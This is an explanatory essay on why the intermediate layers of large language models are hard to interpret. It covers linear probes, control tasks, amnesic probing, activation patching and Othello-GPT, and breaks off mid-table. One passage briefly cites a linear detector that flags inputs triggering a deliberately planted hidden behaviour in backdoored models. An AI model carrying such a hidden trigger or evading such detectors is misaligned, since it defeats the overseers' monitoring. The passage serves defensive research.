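# Why the intermediate layers of large generative models are hard to interpret, and what linear probes miss

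## What an intermediate layer holds and what a linear probe measures

Large generative models are neural networks that produce text, images or other data after training on a simple prediction task, such as guessing the next fragment of a document or removing noise from a picture. The intermediate layers, often several dozen of them, sit between the layer that takes in the input and the layer that delivers the prediction. Developers choose the training task and the number of layers, but not what each layer computes. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find that out, and they usually study intermediate layers with linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "noun" or "verb", from the numbers a layer holds. Probes often succeed, but their success may not explain what the layer does for the model's own task. Judging whether it does requires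 some idea of what a layer holds.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. An embedding step replaces each number with a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers learned during training. The model, usually a transformer, then carries one vector per token position through its layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position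 separately.

Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. This running vector is the residual stream, and the numbers it holds at one layer and one position are an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the equation to show that the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that attention and feed-forward parts have added up to that point. An activation at layer 20 may therefore still contain the input word, some grammar from layer 5 and a half-formed guess at the next word, all summed into one vector with no record of which part added what.

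At the top, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector, and softmax converts any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which measures how improbable the model rated the tokens that came next. The loss falls so regularly as models grow that developers can fit a curve, known as a scaling law, to small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a far larger run from its computing budget. No comparable curve forecasts what the layers of the larger model will do. Barez and colleagues call the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about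 how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen with scale. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports scaling laws for probes across 20 base models, but these forecast how well a probe can read a label from a model, not what the model does with that information.

### Why the middle is harder to read than the ends

A researcher knows which token each vector stands for at the input, and the unembedding matrix converts vectors at the output into scores for tokens. The middle layers, which make up most of the model, have no such mapping. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured how much of the depth this middle region takes up in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained a correction that maps the residual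 stream onto the model's final prediction, then tracked which directions in the stream the correction relied on. Those directions shifted in three phases, which took up on average the first 20% of the depth, the next 59% and the last 21%. Most of the extra layers in deeper models went to the middle phase, which grew by about 0.89 layers for each layer added in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo2.

In the same experiment, applying the unembedding matrix directly to the stream in the two 32-billion-parameter models recovered almost nothing of the final prediction until the last phase. With the trained correction (called a "lens"), the token the model finally predicted ranked first at about 20% of positions from the first layer onwards. Predictive information was therefore present early, but in a different form from the one the unembedding matrix decodes.

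Intermediate layers are also hard to interpret because, according to the superposition hypothesis, models store many more features than their vectors have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents geometrically, usually as a direction in the space of activations. The features can't all be at right angles to one another, but they can come close, because spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. In R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, two unrelated directions have a cosine of about ±0.017, where zero would be an exact right angle (Gangloff, 2026, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*). Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, a measurement of one feature is slightly affected by the others. Storing features this way also means that a single coordinate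 of the vector may respond to several unrelated features.

Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons with mixed responses are common in language models, but Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. Whether or not superposition occurs, no operation in the model singles out the residual stream's coordinate axes. Rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, leaves the computation unchanged. Researchers therefore have to search among infinitely many directions for meaningful ones, and they need a criterion for choosing, which the labels provide in probing.

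The directions also change from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues called this "representational drift" in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), and Gangloff measured it. For each of 201 mathematical concepts, Gangloff averaged a model's activations at each layer over texts about the concept, then subtracted the average over all concepts. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90 between neighbouring layers, and the similarity faded over about ten layers. Vectors built from random selections of texts drifted just as fast, so the drift is a general property of the residual stream rather than of the concepts.

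Much of this movement was orderly. A single linear map, fitted on three quarters of the concepts, predicted where the vectors of the remaining quarter would point four layers later with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91. Assuming that the vectors don't move gave 0.58 to 0.79. Gangloff cautions that using the same texts at every layer can inflate this kind of agreement. In contrast, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Balagansky and colleagues that most features in the residual stream change relatively little across layers. The two results are probably compatible, because small changes between adjacent layers compound. If the cosine from one layer to the next is 0.9, a direction that works well at layer 10 should still work fairly well at layer 11 but poorly at layer 25.

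### The linear probe and its first results

To build a probe, a researcher freezes the model, runs $N$ labelled inputs through it and records the activation $h_i$ at one chosen layer for each input. The probe is then a linear map followed by a softmax,

$$\hat{p}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i + b),$$

with one row of $W$ and one entry of $b$ per label. The researcher adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprise at the correct labels $y_i$:

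$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat{p}_i[y_i].$$

Training a linear probe on a layer's activations leaves the model unchanged. With two labels, the probe consists of one direction in the activation space and a threshold along it. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, which is one reason the method is popular. If the probe beats chance on inputs it has not seen, the label is decodable from that layer.

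In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) presented probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They studied image classifiers. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, they trained a probe to predict those classes at each of 16 points along the depth. The probe's error was 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.94 at the first point and 0.31 at the last, rising only once in between, from 0.76 to 0.77. Probes could also diagnose faults. In a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a connection that skipped the first half, they showed that the skipped half carried no useful signal even though the network as a whole was learning.

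The error falls steadily with depth even though later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, a puzzle that Alain and Bengio discuss. Everything in the later layers comes from the pixels, so information about the class can only stay level or shrink with depth, but it becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract. A probe therefore measures the form of the information as much as its presence. Measuring what training has achieved also requires a comparison with an untrained network. In a small digit classifier before any training, random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

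All these probes used the classifier's own classes as labels. ResNet-50 ends in a linear classifier for those classes and is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as the probe. A probe at an intermediate layer therefore measured progress towards the task the network was trained for. Alain and Bengio noted that probes could use other labels to test for any factor. Most later work on language models has done this, so the probe's labels are not necessarily related to the model's task.

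### Middle layers and labelled tasks in language models

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared all the layers of several language models, including the transformers Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, and Mamba, which has a recurrent-style design. They used each layer's output as a summary of a text and scored it on 32 English tasks from a public benchmark. Ten tasks involve classification, such as identifying the emotion in a message or the intent behind a bank customer's question. Nine involve sentence similarity, six document clustering, four ranking candidate texts and three recognizing duplicates or paraphrases. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Only the classification tasks use a trained classifier, while the rest are scored by distances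 between vectors, so linear probes alone can't explain the pattern.

Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the training objective. Their evidence from vision fits this. In four image transformers that were not trained to predict an image piece by piece, ImageNet classification improved steadily up to the last layer, as it had in ResNet-50. A fifth, AIM, is trained to predict each patch of an image from the ones before it, and its performance peaked in the middle layers, as in a language model. The five models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but it makes it unlikely that the peak in the middle layers is due to text itself.

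The advantage of middle layers looks smaller in more recent models. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on nine such models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Reading the residual stream at 60% of the depth instead of at the end changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. Reading the output of a normalisation step inside the block at the same depth gained 2.0 to 3.5 points over the usual last-layer reading. That step only rescales a vector already in the stream, so the extra accuracy probably comes more from the form of the content than from any difference in the content itself. A curve of probe accuracy by layer therefore depends partly on where in each block the probe reads.

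Researchers disagree about how much this sensitivity counts against linear probes. As *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts, some want the simplest possible probe, so that any success can be attributed to the layer. Others, including Pimentel and colleagues, want the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates what the layer contains. But a strong probe may compute the property itself from partial information in the layer. Control tasks, in which the probe has to learn random labels, help gauge that risk. Even a perfect linear probe has a separate problem that neither approach solves.

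### A perfect probe for something the model ignores

Suppose a model's middle layer holds just two numbers, $(a, b)$, each independently +1 or −1, and the rest of the model outputs the sign of $1 \cdot a + 0 \cdot b$. The output depends only on $a$, but a linear probe for $b$ with weights $(0, 1)$ scores 100%. A probe for $a$ also scores 100%, so probe accuracy can't show which number the model uses. Intervening on the layer can, because setting $b$ to zero in every run leaves every output unchanged, while setting $a$ to zero makes the output the same for every input. In the field's terms, both numbers are decodable, but only $a$ is used.

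Real models could easily contain numbers like $b$, because layers add to the residual stream and training does little to remove harmless leftovers.

Interventions can also mislead. Suppose the layer in the example instead holds $(a, b, a)$ and the output is the sign of the first number plus the third. Deleting the first number doesn't change the output, although the model uses it, because the third number is a copy with the same sign. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that, in real models, an unchanged output after a deletion does not prove that the deleted information was unused. Now suppose instead that the output depends on whether $a$ and $b$ have the same sign. A linear probe for "same sign" can be right on at most three of the four sign combinations, so a researcher who used it would report a weak result for the property that decides every output.

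Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that real transformers should mostly avoid this last problem, because attention and the unembedding matrix both read from the residual stream through linear maps. Any feature read this way must lie along directions that are the same in every context, where a linear probe can find it. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs the model happened to arrange its numbers on a circle, and in those runs the probe also succeeded.

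The experiment supports using linear probes on ordinary language models, whose output is linear, but it also shows a model solving its task with information that a linear probe largely misses. The theorem behind it, Invariant Subspace Necessity, is narrower than its name may suggest. It covers features that are linearly decodable by definition, whereas the feed-forward network in every layer can combine what it reads nonlinearly. The theorem also gives the location of a feature that the model uses, but finding a feature there doesn't show that the model uses it, since the unused number $b$ also lies along a fixed direction.

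### The argument under test

The case against relying on linear probes to explain intermediate layers rests on four premises. A reader can accept some and reject others, and the evidence on each can be assessed separately.

1. A probe measures decodability, not use. Experiments that delete a well-decoded property and leave the output intact would support this, provided they rule out backup copies. The premise would lose most of its force if probe accuracy turned out to predict, over many properties, how much the output changes when a researcher removes them. Accuracy could then stand in for use. For some purposes the distinction does not matter anyway. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for models with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour. It ranked triggered inputs above normal ones more than 99% of the time, and an alarm needs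 nothing more.

2. The labels come from the researcher. The clearest support would be a model in which a linear probe fails under one set of labels and succeeds under another, on the same activations. Against the premise would count any method that works without labels and still arrives at the researcher's categories. Saurez and colleagues report something of the sort: sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, recovered features that line up with the directions of class words such as country names. That is reassuring for categories that have a name. It tells us little about categories that a model might use and nobody has thought to label.

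3. Training optimised the model for another task. Skean and colleagues supply mild support, since the layer closest to predicting the next token is seldom the best one for their labelled tasks. But a different task need not be an unrelated one. Predicting the next word well plausibly requires grammar and a good many facts, so "noun" might be a step in the model's own work even though nobody trained the model to output it. The way to find out is to alter the labelled property inside the model and see whether the next-word predictions shift as they should.

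4. Separate probes on each layer do not show how one layer's content becomes the next's. Suppose probes at layers 10 and 11 both reach 95% for the same label. Layer 11 may have passed the information along untouched, or computed it afresh from something else, and the two accuracies look the same in either case. Tracing methods that uncover steps with no trace in the accuracy curve would bear the premise out. A rule that derived each layer's probe from the one before, and predicted the effect of interventions along the way, would go a long way towards refuting it. The linear map that Gangloff fitted between layers is a start on such a rule, because it predicts where a concept's direction will lie several layers on. It does not identify which attention or feed-forward part put the concept there.

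## Parts of speech in language models: information that is present but not needed

The oldest large body of probing work on language models is about grammatical labels, so these labels are a good test of whether models use what probes can decode. The typical label is a part of speech, such as noun, verb or determiner. Linguists have tagged large collections of text by hand, which gives researchers plenty of labels to train probes on. A word's tag can also depend on its context. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love it".

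BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. According to *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), the steps of a traditional language-processing system appear in BERT's layers in the traditional order: parts of speech, sentence structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. This evidence came from probes, which show where the labels are easy to read but not whether BERT relies on them there. A probe is itself a trained model, so it is also unclear how much of its accuracy comes from the layer.

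### Random labels and the dispute over probe complexity

A probe trained on 40,000 tagged sentences could simply memorise that "the" is a determiner and "pizza" a noun. It would then score well on any layer from which it can tell which word it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this goes. For each distinct word, they drew one of 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often the real tags occur, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "pizza" drew "verb", it counted as a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

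$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}.$$

They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from the same period as BERT.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
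| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on the real tags and by more than 20 points on the random ones. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags, so making a probe linear limits memorisation but doesn't prevent it. Shrinking the hidden layer made the deeper probes more selective on this task, but dropout, the most common way of restraining a probe, did not.

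Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. By accuracy, the second layer is worse than the first and barely better than random weights. But the second layer's selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, and relies on the word's identity to predict its part of speech.

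Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reached the opposite advice: always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a tag $T$ and an activation $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly. However, the expected cross-entropy loss of a probe, $H_q(T \mid R)$, can never be lower than it, which gives a bound:

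$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value. This definition makes no distinction between a probe that reads the tags from the layer and one that "learns the task". Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task because it gives "love" a single tag. This removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging interesting, and the best solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves much memorisation.

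"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" acknowledges that its definition of information has an awkward consequence. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text, and a perfect probe would teach us about English rather than about BERT. The paper also reports results from strong probes in eleven languages, comparing BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech started at 3.61 bits and fell to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Most of the information a probe needs to identify parts of speech is apparently in the word itself, without its context.

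Pimentel and colleagues estimate how much information a layer contains, while Hewitt and Liang measure how much better a given probe does on real labels than on labels it has to memorise. That difference depends on both the probe and how accessible the information is. The improvement with depth in Alain and Bengio's image classifiers was also in accessibility. Pimentel and colleagues agree that many researchers probably want to know about "ease of extraction", and they call for a rigorous definition but don't offer one.

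Later work softened the disagreement but did not end it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes judging probes on accuracy and complexity together, because a researcher can game either one alone. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent, provided the control is random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, yet the paper's other tests suggested that the probe was the most selective. A likely reason is that the activations identify the word, so success on random tags doesn't come from the probe alone.

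Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

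Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. That may be right, but the model may still not use the property, just as the number $b$ goes unused in the earlier two-number example.

### Properties the training task did not require

Researchers can test whether this happens in practice by training a model on a task where a grammatical property can't help, then probing for the property anyway. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Since tense never varies, it can't help a model choose between the three answers. They built similar sets with only singular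 subjects and only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large random samples of the full collection.

They then probed the models' sentence vectors for tense, using sentences in both tenses. The relevant words in the test set had not appeared in the probe's training set. Guessing would score 50%. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe scored 82.8% when the network had been trained on the past tense alone and 82.9% when it had been trained on mixed tenses. Across four models and three properties, making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

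Much of the information came from the word vectors. The models started from GloVe vectors, which had been trained separately on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on the full collection, the probe's accuracy for tense in the same network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. In the matched comparison with random vectors, accuracy was again similar whether tense varied in the training data (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

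The researchers used an artificial task to rule out any hidden use for the information. A recurrent network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer. Probes still detected it well above chance, though less accurately in networks with fewer hidden units. Networks may therefore keep information they don't need partly because they have spare capacity. If so, large language models should keep a lot of unneeded information, but we can't infer that directly from networks with at most 600 hidden units.

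The study has other limits as a guide to language models. None of its models were transformers, and its probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so they were not linear. More importantly, tense matters for predicting the next word, because without information about tense a model will choose the wrong verb forms. Ravichander and colleagues show that a probe can be highly accurate even when the property it predicts is useless to the model. Interventions are needed to find out whether language models use grammar.

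### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical labels from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They started with an ordinary linear probe for the label. For a probe with a single direction $w$, removing what it reads from an activation $h$ means subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

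$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

Now $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input, so this probe gives them all the same output. A probe with several labels has one direction per label, and the method removes these directions together. Other directions may still carry the same information, so the researchers trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe scored at most one point above always guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned activation to BERT's word-prediction layer.

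Any damage to an activation might hurt word prediction, whatever information it removes, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. They also gave the true labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the prediction layer, to see whether the missing labels could explain the worse predictions.

The table shows the results at BERT's last layer when the input was the whole sentence, including the word the model had to predict. Before any removal, the model predicted 94% of words correctly. The activations have 768 dimensions.

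| Label | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
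| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Parts of speech clearly mattered to BERT's predictions. Removing information about the 12 coarse tags lowered word accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, which is closer to how BERT learned, accuracy also fell, from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal left it at 54.6%. Without the tags, BERT apparently lost track of where function words belonged. In some sentences, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Its accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

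Phrase boundaries were the labels that probes could decode, with 83% to 85% accuracy, but that BERT didn't seem to need. Removing them from the last layer slightly improved word prediction when the word was visible. When it was hidden, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Removal had the largest effect in the middle layers, around layers 5 to 7 of 12. The boundary information in the last layer may therefore be left over from processing in earlier layers, which a probe on the last layer alone would not show.

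Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a label's probe accuracy and how much removing it hurt the model (0.085, with a p-value of 0.87). Named entities had the highest probe accuracy, and removing them lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points. Dependency relations had the lowest, and removing them lowered it by 87. But six labels are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the number of directions the method removed varied by label, from 22 to 738. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that high probe accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the information, because their probe accuracy was high and removing them had almost no effect.

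The layers where probes read parts of speech most accurately were also not always the layers where removing that information did the most damage. With the predicted word hidden, probes were accurate only towards the last layers, but removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. With the word visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, and removal did the most damage at layer 11, with a loss of 41 points. These results partly contradict the order in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, which puts parts of speech first. The two studies used BERT models of different sizes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

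### How interventions can mislead

The table also shows a weakness of the method. Removing dependency relations meant deleting 738 of 768 dimensions, and it would be surprising if BERT could predict anything from the remaining 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the dependency and part-of-speech labels. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three label sets. By Elazar and colleagues' criterion, those two results would not be evidence that BERT uses the labels.

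They then tried two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other labels to the average activation of that label. LEACE also uses the labels, and provably removes all linear information about them. For the 45 fine-grained tags, mean projection removed 45 directions instead of 765. Word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. With LEACE, accuracy fell to 71.0%. Removing dependency relations or the 12 coarse tags also affected accuracy with both methods, and giving the labels back raised it to almost 97%.

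The conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech therefore survives, but the original experiment exaggerated how much. For the coarse tags, the cost of removal shrinks from 32 points to 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest the phrase boundaries, for which the data were unavailable. I would expect that result to hold up better than the others, because a method that removes too much should create false signs of use, and here it found none. -- 

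The method removes only linear information, though, so BERT could still have drawn on phrase boundaries stored in some other form.

Later layers can also rebuild what a researcher removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the predicted word visible, the accuracy of probes on the following layers returned to within 6 to 13 points of its usual level. So if removing information from an early layer has little effect on the output, the reason may be that the model recovered the information, not that it didn't use it.

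Swapping information in can mislead in the other direction, by making a model appear to use something that it ignores. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on input B but replaces part of an activation with its value from input A. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches along a single direction $v$ of length one:

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v.$$

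Suppose an activation has two coordinates $(x, y)$ and the rest of the model depends only on $y$. Input A gives $(1, 0)$ and input B gives $(-1, 0)$, so the inputs differ only in $x$, which has no effect on the output. Replacing B's value of $x$ or $y$ with A's therefore leaves the output unchanged. But patching B along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, turns its activation into $(0, 1)$. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in $x$ to activate a pathway through $y$ that the model never uses on these inputs. This can make the diagonal look like the place where the model stores the difference between A and B.

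Makelov and colleagues found real cases of this in a task where a model completes a sentence with the right name, and in the recall of facts. They argue that it should be common in the feed-forward layers and less common in the residual stream. In the residual stream, they also found a direction that passed further checks. Directions found by searching for an effect on the output are most at risk of this problem, since such a search can select the diagonal. In the example, a linear probe would use $x$ because $y$ never varies, and patching along $x$ would correctly show no effect.

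A more general problem arises when researchers test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They choose a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then check that changing a variable through the map has the effect the algorithm predicts. This method is called causal abstraction, and most researchers use linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, so passing the test would not be evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Requiring a linear map avoids this, but assumes that the network stores the variables linearly. The old dispute over how complex a probe should be therefore applies to interventions too, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to settle it.

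### Inflection in 25 models

BERT and ELMo are small and old by current standards. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended the probing work to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and to six languages. They probed the residual stream for each word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

In English, linear probes predicted inflection with around 90% to 100% accuracy at every depth, and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 across models and languages (on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1). Accuracy for the lemma started at 80% to 100% in English and declined with depth, most steeply in BERT and similar models. Its selectivity was close to zero throughout, which Li and Subramani took as a sign that the probes mostly memorised the lemmas. But a lemma is almost entirely determined by the form of the word, and so are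 the random labels in the control task. Predicting the lemma is therefore mostly a matter of memorising words, so low selectivity is weak evidence about what the layer contains. Pimentel and colleagues raised much the same objection.

Li and Subramani also tried an intervention, in which they added the average difference between activations for two inflections, such as "-ed" and "-ing", to the activation of a word like "jumped". In most models, even moderate changes led the probe to classify the word as an "-ing" form. Li and Subramani measured this effect with the probe, not from the model's output. Moving an activation from the average of one class towards the average of another should change a linear probe's answer whether or not the model uses the difference, so the result does not show that the model uses it.

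Even by this measure, a label in some models could be easy to read from a layer but hard to change, at least with this kind of edit. Qwen2.5 and a few others have middle layers in which a handful of directions account for nearly all the variation between activations. Steering became less effective in those layers, while probe accuracy stayed high.

Li and Subramani acknowledge that their classifiers detect correlations and that they didn't measure how steering affects what the models write. Their results make it very likely that inflection is linearly available at every depth of current language models, and the selectivity scores make it unlikely that memorisation explains the whole result. The results don't show at which layers, if any, the models use inflection to predict the next word. To find out, someone would have to change "jumped" to "jumping" inside the model and check whether the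 words that follow change to fit.

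## Othello boards: how the choice of labels decides what a linear probe finds

Nobody knows for certain which properties of ordinary text a model needs to track to predict the next word. A board game removes much of that uncertainty because its rules determine which moves can come next. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used the game in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to test whether a model that sees only lists of moves also represents the board.

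### A model that sees only moves

Li and colleagues' model, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer with 8 layers and activations of 512 numbers. It has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill (the four in the centre start full). They trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained no board, rules or colours. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had not seen.

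Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error of 11.3% after the model's first layer and 1.7% after its seventh. On the untrained network, their error stayed above 25%, so the probes' extra complexity could not explain the improvement by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

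To find out whether the model uses this representation, they edited it. They picked one disc, such as a white disc at E6, and adjusted the activation by gradient descent to make the nonlinear probe classify it as black. They repeated the edit in each of the last five layers, because later layers would otherwise still draw on information about the original board. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. So the model does use its representation of the board to choose moves, and at this point linear probes seemed to be the wrong tool for reading that representation.

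### The same activations with different labels

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but changed the labels. Their linear probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table compares the percentage accuracy of these probes and probes for colour at successive points in the residual stream.

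| Point | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
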